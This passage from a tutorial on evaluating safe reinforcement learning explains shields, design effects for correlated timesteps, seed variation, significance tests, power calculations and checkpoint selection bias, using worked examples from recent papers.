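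In one task, an agent that chose its actions at random controlled a delivery drone, and the limit on the probability of a bad outcome was 1%. Model checking showed that the probability with an existing type of shield was 1.6%, which broke the limit. In a test of 500 episodes, a policy with a 1.6% failure rate would fail eight times on average and one with a 1% rate five times, a difference that chance could easily produce. Model checking has no sampling error, so it can distinguish two such rates.

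The simulated failure rate for the changing shield was 1.0%, right at the limit. If exactly 1% of 60,000 independent episodes were unsafe, the Wilson interval would run from 0.92% to 1.08%, so the simulation is not precise enough to show whether the shield met the limit. Heck and colleagues prove separately that it does.

A probability of exactly zero was also possible in all their tasks, but achieving it could mean blocking most of the agent's chosen actions. The classical shield, which blocks any action that adds even a slight risk, reached zero. In a small grid with slippery cells and a pit, it allowed only 2% of the actions chosen by an agent that optimized only for reward. A shield with a limit of 10% allowed about 20% of them.

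All these guarantees apply to the model. Heck and colleagues assume that the designer knows it completely. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues require knowledge of the parts that affect safety, which they call a strong assumption. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead estimates the model during training and updates the shield every 1,000 episodes. As a benchmark, it includes an "oracle" shield that has the true model.

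A model estimated from data carries the uncertainty of a finite sample. Suppose an agent has taken an action 300 times in some state without a failure. By the rule of three, the true probability of failure could still be about 1%. If it is, but the model sets it to zero, model checking will give a precise answer for the wrong environment. Counting violations is therefore useful even when a proof rules them out, because a single violation would show that an assumption is false or that the software has a bug.

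## Why training timesteps are not independent observations

The interval formulas in the previous section assume independent observations, but training timesteps are not independent. Treating each one as a separate observation can make a safety rate look dozens of times more precise than it is.

### Streaks, learning and a shared start

Violations come in streaks, as when a robot stays inside a danger zone, and each further violation in a streak adds little information. *CRAX* contains an extreme case. In its Circle task, a robot earns reward for orbiting a fixed point and incurs a cost when it leaves the permitted area. PPO, which ignores costs, learned an orbit outside the boundary. In the episode that the paper plots, the robot stayed outside the whole time, and all of its violations came from that one learned behavior.

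Learning also connects timesteps that are far apart, because early events change the policy, which affects later events. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes this in a task where one aircraft must avoid another. The shield estimates risk from the agent's own experience and gives pessimistic estimates for unfamiliar actions. If the agent happened to find an imperfect route early on, the shield rated it safer than barely explored alternatives and kept the agent on it, even if a safer route existed. A chance event near the start of a run can therefore affect the violation rate until the end.

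Dependence between timesteps matters for proofs as well as statistics. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shield that expands the set of permitted states as the agent learns. The method uses the agent's experience to suggest a larger set but requires separate data to certify it. Those data must come from a second copy of the environment, with fresh starts, its own random seed and a policy chosen in advance. The two copies can run at the same time, but the guarantee would no longer hold if the learning agent's current policy determined which certification data to collect.

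Finally, all the timesteps of a run share one random initialisation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this among the causes of variation between runs, along with randomness in the environment, exploration, and the order in which the algorithm reuses stored experience. The effect can be large. On the hardest tasks in *CRAX*, an agent occasionally failed to learn a useful policy at all, which affects every later timestep of that run.

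### The design effect

Survey researchers have long dealt with the same problem. People in the same village tend to give similar answers, so 1,000 interviews in ten villages are worth fewer than 1,000 interviews spread across the country. The *design effect* is the factor by which this similarity increases the variance of an average. For groups of equal size,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = n ÷ design effect

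where n is the total number of observations and m is the number in each group. The Greek letter ρ (rho) stands for the correlation between two observations from the same group. If the groups are episodes, ρ is 0 when two timesteps from the same episode are no more alike than two from different episodes. It is 1 when every episode is either safe throughout or unsafe throughout.

Take 100,000 timesteps in episodes of 1,000, with ρ = 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.05 = 50.95, so the effective sample size is 100,000/50.95, or about 2,000. Other values of ρ give:

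| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 2.0 | 50,000 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 9,100 |
| 0.05 | 51 | 2,000 |
| 0.2 | 201 | 500 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 |

When groups are large, a within-group correlation of only ρ = 0.01 can reduce the effective sample size to less than a tenth of the number of observations.

If 500 of the 100,000 timesteps were violations, the safety rate would be 99.5%. The Wilson interval for 100,000 independent timesteps runs from 99.45% to 99.54%. With the effective sample size of about 2,000, it runs from 99.08% to 99.73%, which is about seven times as wide.

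Researchers can estimate the design effect from a log without calculating ρ. They calculate the violation rate of each episode, then divide the variance of these rates by v(1 − v)/m, the variance that independent timesteps would produce. In the earlier example of a robot whose visits to a danger zone each last 20 timesteps, the design effect is about 20 if the visits are rare and independent of each other, because the visits are the independent events and each one contributes 20 violations. With episodes of 1,000 timesteps, this corresponds to ρ = 0.019. Longer episodes would reduce ρ but leave the design effect at about 20, so researchers should not reuse a value of ρ from one task for another with a different episode length.

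This correction is enough for a frozen policy tested on independent episodes. During training, the episodes in a run are related, so the relevant group is the whole run.

### Five runs of two methods

Imagine that researchers train each of two methods five times, for a million timesteps per run, and obtain these violation rates:

| Method | Violation rates of the five runs, in per cent | Average | Safety rate |
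|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 1.2 | 0.6 | 99.4% |
| B | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.4 | 99.6% |

Pooling the timesteps gives 30,000 violations in five million for A and 20,000 in five million for B. The standard comparison of two proportions divides their difference by its standard error, the typical size of the error that chance would cause. The combined violation rate is 0.5%, so

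z = (0.006 − 0.004) ÷ √(0.005 × 0.995 × (1/5,000,000 + 1/5,000,000)) ≈ 45

The usual threshold for a significant result is a z of 2, so a z of 45 would seem to leave no doubt that B is better.

The calculation changes completely if each run counts as one observation. The standard deviation between runs is 0.354 percentage points for A and 0.200 for B, so

t = (0.6 − 0.4) ÷ √(0.354²/5 + 0.200²/5) = 0.2/0.182 ≈ 1.1

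If the methods were equally safe and the runs' rates roughly followed a bell curve, about 31% of such experiments would produce a t at least this far from zero by chance, so this result is no evidence of a difference. Four of A's five runs are within the range of B's runs, and most of the gap comes from A's one bad run. Without that run, A would average 0.45%, which is 0.05 percentage points more than B.

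Five runs of each method are also too few to show that the methods are equally safe. A 95% interval for A's violation rate minus B's extends from about −0.2 to 0.6 percentage points, so B could be much safer or A could be slightly safer.

The z of 45 shows only that these five runs of A had a higher violation rate than these five runs of B. The t of 1.1 concerns whether that difference would hold if someone trained the methods again. Similarly, if a study put five people on each of two diets and weighed every person a million times, the weights would be extremely precise, but the study would still have only five people on each diet.

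### Why longer runs do not help

The design effect gives the same answer if we treat runs as the groups. For method A, ρ is the variance between runs divided by the variance of a single timestep:

ρ = 0.00354² ÷ (0.006 × 0.994) ≈ 0.0021

This is tiny, but m is now a million, so the design effect is about 2,100. A's five million timesteps carry about as much information as 2,400 independent ones.

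When groups are this large, the effective sample size is almost exactly the number of runs divided by ρ, which for method A is 5/0.0021, or about 2,400. Training each run for ten times as many timesteps would leave it almost unchanged, while ten times as many runs would raise it to about 24,000.

This assumes that the variation between runs stays the same. Longer training may shrink it if all the runs end up with similar policies, or increase it if some runs become unstable. Either change would come from how the agents behave, not from averaging over more timesteps, and has to be measured by comparing runs.

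A claim about a training method therefore needs several runs, with one figure from each, while a claim about one particular policy needs only many episodes of that policy. For example, an engineer who plans to use a robot controller without training it further needs to know how that controller performs over many episodes. How other seeds would have turned out doesn't affect that decision, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to repeat the training.

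### What studies of random seeds have found

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) made the problem widely known. It trained an algorithm called TRPO ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average reward. The curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test gave p = 0.0016. However, ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this one split shows that such a large difference is possible but doesn't show how often it occurs.

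Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often statistical tests find a difference between runs of the same algorithm. In their first example, "Algo1" and "Algo2" were the same algorithm, run with five seeds each, yet two tests both found a significant difference in reward. They then took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two random groups from them, and counted how often a test found a significant difference. At the 5% level, this should happen 5% of the time. With five runs per group, it happened slightly more often than that with Welch's t-test (the kind used in the five-run example) and about 10% of the time with a bootstrap test.

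A widely cited 2021 paper by Agarwal and colleagues extended the criticism to comparisons across many Atari games. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), they found that comparing only the averages of five runs per game produces false positives more than half the time. Two averages are almost never equal, so a change to an algorithm that has no effect will appear to help in about half of all comparisons if nobody considers the uncertainty. Several well-known improvements disappeared or reversed once Agarwal and colleagues accounted for uncertainty.

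They also recommended the *interquartile mean*, which drops the top and bottom quarter of the runs before averaging. It gives a more stable estimate of typical reward, but it is risky for safety because it can hide a bad run that someone training a real machine would want to know about. With five runs, it would drop roughly the best and the worst, which lowers A's average violation rate from 0.6% to 0.5% by removing the run at 1.2%.

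More recent work has put numbers on how many runs are enough. *CRAX* trained its eight methods with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks and calculated the 95% confidence interval for the final score with different numbers of seeds. The table gives the average distance from the middle of the interval to its edge, as a percentage of the mean score:

| Seeds | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% |
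| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

These figures average over reward and cost, so the uncertainty for cost alone may differ. The paper concludes that seeds beyond the fifth help little on most tasks, and it uses ten. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on two navigation tasks but about 30% on three harder ones.

The conclusion about five seeds is too generous for comparisons near 100%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the usual interval as the mean plus or minus t × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation between n runs and t is a multiplier that is larger for small samples. The half-width is 1.24s with five runs, 0.72s with ten and 0.47s with twenty. If s stayed the same, the half-widths for method A would be 0.44, 0.25 and 0.17 percentage points. Going from five runs to twenty therefore substantially improves a comparison between methods that differ by 0.2 points.

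A few runs can also agree by luck. On two of the *CRAX* tasks, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from 20, because the first three happened to give similar results. The same could happen with method A. If its first three runs had been those at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5%, the researchers would have reported 0.4% plus or minus 0.25 points. Both the violation rate and the interval would have been smaller than those from all five runs, and the researchers could not have predicted the run at 1.2% from those three results.

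*What Broke & Why* (2026) reaches a more demanding conclusion for post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after its initial training. Its scores had a standard deviation of about five percentage points between seeds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, researchers would need 16 seeds per method for a gain of five points, 44 for three points and about 99 for two. Halving the gain quadruples the number of seeds needed. The number depends on the size of the gain relative to the variation between runs, so even a small difference between safety rates can be detectable if the rates vary little from run to run. By the same formula, detecting the difference of 0.2 points between A and B would take about 33 runs of each method.

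### Resampling whole runs

The *bootstrap* calculates an interval without assuming a bell curve. To compare methods A and B, a computer draws five of A's runs at random, returning each to the pool before the next draw, so some runs may appear more than once and others not at all. It averages their violation rates, draws and averages B's runs in the same way, and records the difference between the two averages. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded differences forms the interval.

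Each draw has to be a whole run. Drawing individual timesteps would repeat the mistake of pooling and give an interval of 0.2 plus or minus 0.009 points. For one frozen policy, each draw should be a whole episode, which keeps streaks of violations intact. The resulting interval applies only to that policy, however many episodes it uses.

With three to five runs, bootstrap intervals are too narrow, because the bootstrap can only recombine the runs it has. Five runs give just 126 different combinations, and three runs give ten. No combination can have a higher average than the worst run, even though a sixth run might be worse. About a third of the draws from A's five runs leave out the one at 1.2% (0.8⁵ = 0.33). The bootstrap interval for the difference between A and B is about −0.1 to 0.5 points, compared with −0.2 to 0.6 for the t-based interval. Colas and colleagues advise against the bootstrap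 test with fewer than 20 runs.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, however, describes bootstrap intervals as often more robust, because scores in this field tend to be skewed, with occasional extreme values. This advice is aimed particularly at comparisons that combine several tasks, where ten tasks with five runs each provide 50 runs to draw from. For a single task with five runs, the warning from Colas and colleagues applies.

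*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trained each variant of its algorithm with the same 50 seeds, which gave it enough runs for resampling whole runs to work well, and drew 50,000 bootstrap samples. Because the variants shared seeds, it could subtract their results seed by seed before averaging, which narrows the interval if a seed that is lucky for one variant tends to be lucky for the other.

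The bootstrap fails when all the runs have the same result. If none of five runs had a violation, every draw would also have none, and the interval would have zero width. The same paper used a Wilson interval instead when all 50 runs of a variant reached a certain stage of their task. This put the probability that a new run would reach that stage between 92.9% and 100%.

### Two studies with many runs

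Most comparisons in this field use far fewer runs. Ray and colleagues used three per experiment, and Zhang and colleagues used five. The counts of unsafe policies in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* also came from five runs per method. Successive policies in a run differ by only one update, so CPO's nine unsafe policies on the single integrator could all come from one short stretch of a single run.

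*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested 21 configurations of its method and baselines and ran each one 100 times. With 100 runs, the standard error of an average is a tenth of the standard deviation between runs. For a method as variable as A, the standard error would be 0.035 percentage points instead of 0.158.

The study trained agents 100 times for each of 21 configurations, even though its measurements of the final policies' safety had no sampling error within a run. It computed each policy's probability of an unsafe episode by model checking, so the only remaining uncertainty came from differences between runs. This much repetition was practical partly because the environments had at most 2,000 states and the agents stored their estimates in a table instead of a neural network. Many research groups could not train a large network that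 many times.

Hashimoto and colleagues treated each run as one observation. They trained agents with 30 seeds to drive an underpowered car up a hill, and counted a run as fully safe if none of its 4,000 training timesteps was unsafe. DQN, a standard algorithm, had 9 fully safe runs out of 30 without their shield and 30 out of 30 with it. A second algorithm, SARSA, had the same results.

A difference this large is convincing with 30 runs. The Wilson interval is 17% to 48% for 9 out of 30 and 89% to 100% for 30 out of 30. The result is less conclusive about how safe the shielded agents are, since by the rule of three up to 10% of new runs could still contain a violation. Pooling the 120,000 timesteps would give an upper limit of 0.0025% per timestep, but that is unjustified if the timesteps within a run depend on one another. The shielded results also use the final "safety-priority" settings.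 If the researchers chose those settings using the same 30 seeds, the agents might do slightly worse on new ones.

Counting fully safe runs treats a run with one unsafe timestep the same as a run with a thousand. The count is also uninformative when training is long enough for almost every run to contain a violation, as in the example of methods A and B, where all ten runs would count as unsafe. In that case, it is better to report each run's violation rate.

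## Testing whether one method is safer than another

Suppose policy A has 5 unsafe episodes in 500 and policy B has 1 in 500. The risk ratio is 5, but if the two policies were equally safe, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five.

This chance is called the *p-value*, and researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The threshold loses its meaning if they try several analyses and keep the one that favours their method. They should therefore settle four things, in this order, before they look at any results:

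1. What the claim is about. "These two frozen policies differ" is a different claim from "these two training methods differ".
2. What counts as one observation. For frozen policies it is an episode, and for training methods it is a whole training run.
3. How to measure the difference, for example in percentage points or as a ratio of violation rates.
4. Which test to use, at what significance level, and on how many episodes or runs.

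The unit a paper tests doesn't always match the claim it makes. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) compared driving agents with and without an added safety component on the same 1,000 scenarios, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size. A thousand pairs are good evidence of how those trained agents would compare on further scenarios, but much weaker evidence about newly trained agents, because there were only four training seeds.

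### Two frozen policies

*Fisher's exact test* treats the total number of unsafe episodes as fixed and calculates the probability that chance alone would divide them between the policies at least as unevenly as observed. Policies A and B have six unsafe episodes between them. If they are equally safe and each ran 500 episodes, each unsafe episode is about as likely to be A's as B's, like a coin toss. The chance of getting at least five heads or at least five tails in six tosses is 14/64, or 0.219. The exact calculation, which accounts for the fixed number of episodes, gives a p-value of 0.217.

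With 500 episodes per method, a difference becomes significant at 6 unsafe episodes against 0, 8 against 1, or 10 against 2. Fisher's test is cautious and produces false positives in fewer than 5% of tests when failures are rare. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), a paper on comparing robot policies, describes Barnard's test as a powerful alternative. Unlike Fisher's test, it doesn't treat the total number of unsafe episodes as fixed. Its p-value for 5 against 1 is about 0.13, so that difference is still not significant.

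An interval shows which differences remain plausible. *Newcombe's interval* for a difference combines the Wilson intervals of the two rates. Let d be v_A − v_B, and let L and U be the lower and upper Wilson limits of each violation rate. Then

lower limit = d − √((v_A − L_A)² + (U_B − v_B)²)

upper limit = d + √((U_A − v_A)² + (v_B − L_B)²)

The Wilson intervals for the rate of unsafe episodes are 0.43% to 2.32% for A and 0.04% to 1.12% for B. The observed difference is 0.8 percentage points, and Newcombe's interval runs from −0.29 to 2.13. A could be slightly safer than B, or unsafe in about two more episodes per hundred. According to *Statistical Methods in Recent HIV Noninferiority Trials*, Newcombe compared eleven methods and found that this method had better coverage than any of the simple ones, although most of his samples had only 5 to 50 observations.

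For the risk ratio, the usual interval works on a log scale. If x is the number of unsafe episodes and n the number of episodes, it is

ln(v_A/v_B) ± 1.96 × √(1/x_A − 1/n_A + 1/x_B − 1/n_B)

Converting the limits back to ratios gives 0.59 to 43. The interval is so wide mainly because B's single unsafe episode contributes 1/x_B = 1 to the sum under the square root.

The formula fails if B has no unsafe episodes, and adding ½ to each count only partly solves the problem. With 6 unsafe episodes against 0, it gives a ratio of 13 and an interval from 0.73 to 230, which includes 1 even though Fisher's test finds a significant difference (p = 0.03). When unsafe episodes are rare and both policies ran equally many episodes, it is better to calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval for A's share of the unsafe episodes. A share of s corresponds to a ratio of s/(1 − s). If A has all six, the interval for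 its share starts at 54%, so the interval for the ratio starts at 1.2 and has no upper limit. A more refined option is an approximate score interval with ½ added to the counts, which performed best in a comparison of 73 intervals. *Compbdt*, a program for comparing diagnostic tests, uses this interval.

### The same starting states for both policies

In a simulator, researchers can run both policies from the same 500 starting states. Some starting states are harder than others, and pairing removes this source of variation. The results then form a table like this one, which again has 5 unsafe episodes for A and 1 for B:

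| | B safe | B unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A safe | 495 | 0 |
| A unsafe | 4 | 1 |

*McNemar's test* uses only the starting states on which the policies had different outcomes. Here there are four, and A was unsafe in all of them. If the policies were equally safe, the chance of a 4–0 split in either direction would be 2/16, so the exact p-value is 0.125. The result depends on which starting states led to unsafe episodes, as well as on each policy's total. If B's unsafe episode had come from a starting state that A handled safely, the totals would be the same, but the split would be 5–1 and the p-value 0.219.

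The exact version is conservative for the same reason as Fisher's test. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) recommend the *mid-p* version in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*. This version subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. For the 4–0 split, this gives 0.125 − 0.0625 = 0.0625.

The choice between the exact and mid-p versions of the test can decide whether a result is significant. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), a new robot policy did better than the old one on 19 episodes of the RoboTwin benchmark and worse on 8. The paper reports the exact p-value, 0.052, while the mid-p value would be 0.036. Either version is defensible, but only if the researchers choose it before they know the result.

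### The audit of the LIBERO benchmark

LIBERO is a collection of simulated tasks in which a robot arm follows written instructions. It measures success rather than safety, but its best scores are close to 100%, so comparing them raises the same statistical problem. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) examined papers that claimed to beat the previous best result on LIBERO and other benchmarks. They counted 79 papers with LIBERO results in March 2026 alone.

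Most papers publish only an average score, which is not enough for a paired test. Jiang and colleagues therefore considered every set of episode outcomes that could have produced the two published scores. They called a gain provably significant if a one-sided paired test at the 5% level would be significant for all of those sets. If the test would be significant for some sets and not for others, the gain was inconclusive. These were the shares of provably significant claims:

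| Benchmark | Provably significant claims |
|---|---|
| LIBERO | 19.8% |
| SimplerEnv | 19.7% |
| RoboCasa | 53.3% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 73.7% |

About four in five LIBERO claims were therefore not provably significant. These include inconclusive gains as well as gains that could not be significant under any outcomes, so four in five is not the share of claims that were false. RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 have higher shares of provably significant claims partly because they have fewer published results, which leaves larger gaps between scores.

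A LIBERO suite has 10 tasks with 50 episodes each. If the previous best score is 98.0%, the audit's formulas show that a gain of 0.4 points or less (up to two episodes) can never be significant, while a gain of 1.4 points (seven episodes) always is. For gains in between, significance depends on which episodes each policy failed.

*ZERITH V2.5* (Han, Ruby et al., 2026) reports 98.95% on LIBERO, against 98.5% for the best earlier system it lists. If each score came from 2,000 episodes, the number used in the paper's controlled LIBERO tests, the systems failed 21 and 30 times, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.26. On a real robot, the new system failed 3 of 100 pick-and-place trials, compared with 5 for one rival (p = 0.72) and 16 for another (p = 0.003). Of these two comparisons, only the one with the rival that failed 16 times is good evidence of a difference.

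Han and colleagues rely mainly on LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of LIBERO with altered camera angles, lighting and instructions, because it separates the methods better. Their system scored 93.7% on it, and the best rival they list scored 85.7%. Safety researchers could also use a harder test to get more failures to count, but the result would apply to the harder conditions.

Jiang and colleagues ask benchmark organisers to require the outcome of every episode, so that anyone can run the paired test. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* had such data for LIBERO, where each policy made three attempts at each of 2,000 starting scenes. Its method failed 0.47 percentage points less often than the baseline, with a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.82, calculated by resampling whole scenes rather than single attempts. Paired data can therefore establish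 a difference of less than half a percentage point, at least for those particular trained policies.

### Comparing training methods

To compare training methods, the test uses one violation rate from each run. An occasional bad run often skews these rates, so it helps to take their logarithms before applying Welch's t-test. Exponentiating the difference between the average logs gives the ratio of the two methods' typical violation rates, where "typical" means the geometric mean. In the earlier example of two methods with five runs each, method A's typical rate is 1.47 times method B's, with a 95% interval of 0.70 to 3.1 and a p-value of 0.26. The geometric mean gives less weight to a very bad run than an ordinary average does, so researchers should also compare the ordinary averages if the total number of violations is what matters.

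A *permutation test* compares the methods without assuming that the rates or their logs follow a bell curve. If the methods were equivalent, the labels A and B would be arbitrary. A computer can therefore try all 252 ways of splitting the ten runs into two groups of five and count how many give a difference at least as large as the observed one. On the log scale, 74 do, so the p-value is 74/252, or 0.29.

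The number of possible splits limits how small the p-value can be. With three runs of each method there are 20 splits, so a two-sided test can't give a p-value below 2/20 = 0.10, however large the difference. With five runs of each, the minimum is 2/252 = 0.008. If the two methods share random seeds, researchers can compare them seed by seed, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) does in a study of language models. Its test covers every combination of plus and minus signs for the paired differences. Five pairs give 32 combinations and a minimum p-value of 0.0625, so a result can't be significant at the 0.05 level with fewer than six pairs.

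*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) used one-sided permutation tests to compare the costs of safe learning methods. With five runs of its main method and three of each rival, there are 56 ways to split the runs in each comparison, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.018. Six of the eight comparisons reached this minimum when each run was measured by its average cost over the last ten recorded epochs, but only three did when it was measured by its cost in the final epoch alone. Averaging over ten epochs is sensible because it reduces noise, but this choice can make a large difference to the results.

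Adding runs only when a result falls short also makes a false positive more likely, just as extending a test of a single policy does. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) reported a p-value of 0.30 for one safety effect with three runs per group, then 0.018 after extending the main method to five runs. The additional runs are still useful evidence, despite this risk.

Researchers can also model the violation counts directly. The simplest count model, the Poisson distribution, assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean. Method A averaged 6,000 violations per run, so its runs should differ by a standard deviation of only √6,000, or about 77. The actual standard deviation was about 3,500. A *negative binomial* model allows for this extra variation:

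ln(expected violations) = ln T + a + b × method

variance = μ + kμ²

Here T is the number of timesteps, and "method" is 1 for A and 0 for B, so eᵇ is A's violation rate divided by B's. In the lower line, μ is the expected number of violations, and k measures how much more the runs vary than a Poisson distribution predicts. The model handles runs of different lengths, but five runs are too few to estimate k well, so the p-values tend to be too small.

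A t-test on logarithms can't include runs without violations, because zero has no logarithm. Adding ½ to every count avoids the zeros, but the result then depends on the number added. A count model and a permutation test on the original rates can both handle zeros. Another option is the Mann-Whitney test, which uses only the order of the runs. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) used it because some training runs had crashed early, which left them with very low scores.

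If most runs have no violations, it makes more sense to compare each method's share of runs with at least one violation. Fisher's test then applies to runs instead of episodes. With five runs of each method, the difference is just significant (p = 0.048) if four runs of one method have violations and none of the other's do.

### How many episodes or runs a comparison needs

The *power* of a test is the chance that it finds a significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. Suppose policies A and B really do have failure rates of 1% and 0.2%. Fisher's test with 500 episodes each would then be significant only about 20% of the time. For two rates, the approximate number of independent episodes needed per policy is

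n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [v_A(1 − v_A) + v_B(1 − v_B)] ÷ (v_A − v_B)²

Testing whether safety rates of 99.5% and 99.9% differ requires a sample size for each method of (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.004975 + 0.000999)/0.004², or about 2,900. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 to a power of 80%.

| Safety rates | Episodes per policy | Unsafe episodes expected in total |
|---|---|---|
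| 99.0% and 99.8% | 1,500 | 18 |
| 99.5% and 99.9% | 2,900 | 18 |
| 99.0% and 99.5% | 4,700 | 70 |
| 99.9% and 99.99% | 10,600 | 12 |
| 99.0% and 99.1% | 148,000 | 2,800 |

The number of unsafe episodes in the right-hand column depends almost entirely on the risk ratio. Detecting a fivefold difference in risk takes about 18 unsafe episodes, and detecting a twofold difference takes about 70. Safer policies need longer tests because they take longer to produce the same number of unsafe episodes. With so few unsafe episodes, the formula slightly overstates the test's power. For safety rates of 99.5% and 99.9%, Fisher's test would have a power of about 77%.

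Detecting the difference between 99.0% and 99.1% would take about 148,000 episodes per policy, or 148 million timesteps if each episode lasted 1,000 timesteps. A gap of 0.4 points is much easier to detect near 100% than near 50%, where telling 50.0% from 50.4% takes about 245,000 episodes per policy.

For training methods, the corresponding formula is

runs per method = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ²

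where Δ is the difference to be detected and σ is the standard deviation between runs. *What Broke & Why* warns against using the variation between checkpoints of one run, or between the questions in one evaluation, because neither shows how much a newly trained run would differ. In the five-run example, σ is about 0.5 on the log scale. Detecting a twofold difference would take about 9 runs of each method, a 1.5-fold difference about 25, and a 1.1-fold difference about 440. These numbers are rough, since σ itself comes from ten runs.

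The formulas require a guess at the true difference, and a wrong guess makes the test too short or too long. *Sequential tests* let researchers check the results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough. They use stricter thresholds so that repeated checking doesn't raise the rate of false positives. In one set of simulated robot comparisons, *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) found that sequential tests needed 25% to 35% fewer evaluations than the planned 2,000.

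### Several comparisons and the best checkpoint

A paper may test its method against several baselines on several tasks. If there are no real differences, each test has up to a 5% chance of a false positive, and eight independent tests have up to a 34% chance of at least one. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so with eight tests a p-value has to be below 0.00625. *Holm's method* is never less powerful than the Bonferroni correction. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next smallest with 0.05/7 and so on, and stops at the first one that isn't significant.

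None of the eight comparisons in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* could have passed either correction, because the lowest possible p-value was 0.018, even if every run of one method had been safer than every run of the other. Running each competing method five times instead of three would have lowered this minimum to 0.004.

Researchers disagree about when to correct for multiple tests. On each task, *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* compares five methods with a baseline, treats these comparisons as one family, and corrects for five tests. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* makes no correction, arguing that each of its comparisons answers a separate question. That is reasonable if the paper draws a separate conclusion from each test, but not if it concludes that the method improved safety on at least one task, since a single false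 positive would be enough to support that conclusion. As *Probe with Participation Trophies* acknowledges, a correction also covers only the tests that researchers list, not earlier choices of protocol or hypothesis.

Choosing the best checkpoint is a less visible kind of multiple comparison. Suppose a training run saves 20 checkpoints, all with a true safety rate of 99%, and researchers test each on 500 independent episodes. There is a 56% chance that at least one checkpoint has at most one unsafe episode. If the researchers reported only that checkpoint, they would report a safety rate of 99.8% or better for a policy that is no safer than the others.

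Jiang and colleagues measured this effect with their own small model on LIBERO, which has no separate set of episodes for choosing a checkpoint. The final checkpoints averaged 95.1% across four suites, while the best ones averaged 97.6%. This 2.5-point gain is larger than many improvements claimed in papers.

The remedy is to choose a checkpoint using one set of episodes and report its results on another. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* chose one checkpoint per run from evaluations of ten episodes, then tested it on 1,000. Ten episodes are too few to identify the safest checkpoint, because a policy with a safety rate of 99% completes all ten safely about 90% of the time. But if the 1,000 test episodes are new, lucky results in the ten-episode evaluations don't inflate the reported rate.

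### Showing that a method is no less safe

Researchers sometimes want to show that a faster or cheaper method is as safe as the old one. A p-value above 0.05 can't show this, because a small test will usually miss even a large difference. In a *non-inferiority test*, researchers first choose a margin, the largest loss of safety they would accept. They conclude that any loss of safety is within this margin if the whole 95% confidence interval for the new method's violation rate minus the old method's lies below it.

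The interval for policy B's failure rate minus policy A's runs from −2.13 to 0.29 percentage points. Its upper end is within the margin of 0.5 points, so B counts as no less safe than A, even though the test did not show that it was safer. The same data can't show that A is no less safe than B, because A's failure rate could be as much as 2.13 points higher.

Near 100%, a margin that sounds small can be far too wide. If the old method is unsafe in 0.1% of episodes, a margin of 0.5 percentage points would allow the new method to be unsafe in 0.6%, six times as many. A margin of 0.1 points would allow no more than a doubling, but the test would need many more episodes. If both methods have a true safety rate of 99.9%, an 80% chance of passing requires about 15,700 episodes per method, compared with roughly 630 for the wider margin.

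Safety can also decline over repeated non-inferiority tests. If each of five successive methods is just under 0.1 points worse than the one before it, the last is almost 0.5 points worse than the original. Comparing every new method with the original baseline prevents this.

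## Reading and writing a table of safety rates

Readers of a results table often have to work out which episodes a figure such as "0.99 ± 0.01" covers and what the ± means. The main table in the 2026 version of *SB-TRPO* is useful for practice because it gives the reward and cost as well as the safety figure, so readers can check the numbers against one another.

### What the SB-TRPO table measures

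The paper presents an algorithm, also called SB-TRPO, for tasks in which any violation is unacceptable. It compares the algorithm with ten others on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using these two measures:

safety probability = (1/N) × Σ 1[Cᵢ = 0]

safe reward = (1/N) × Σ Rᵢ × 1[Cᵢ = 0]

N is the number of episodes, and Rᵢ and Cᵢ are the total reward and total cost of episode i. The term 1[Cᵢ = 0] is 1 if the episode had no violations and 0 otherwise. The safety probability is therefore the share of safe episodes, and the safe reward is the average reward with unsafe episodes counted as zero. If four episodes earn 10, 10, 10 and 14, and the last one is unsafe, the safety probability is 75%, the average reward is 11 and the safe reward is 7.5.

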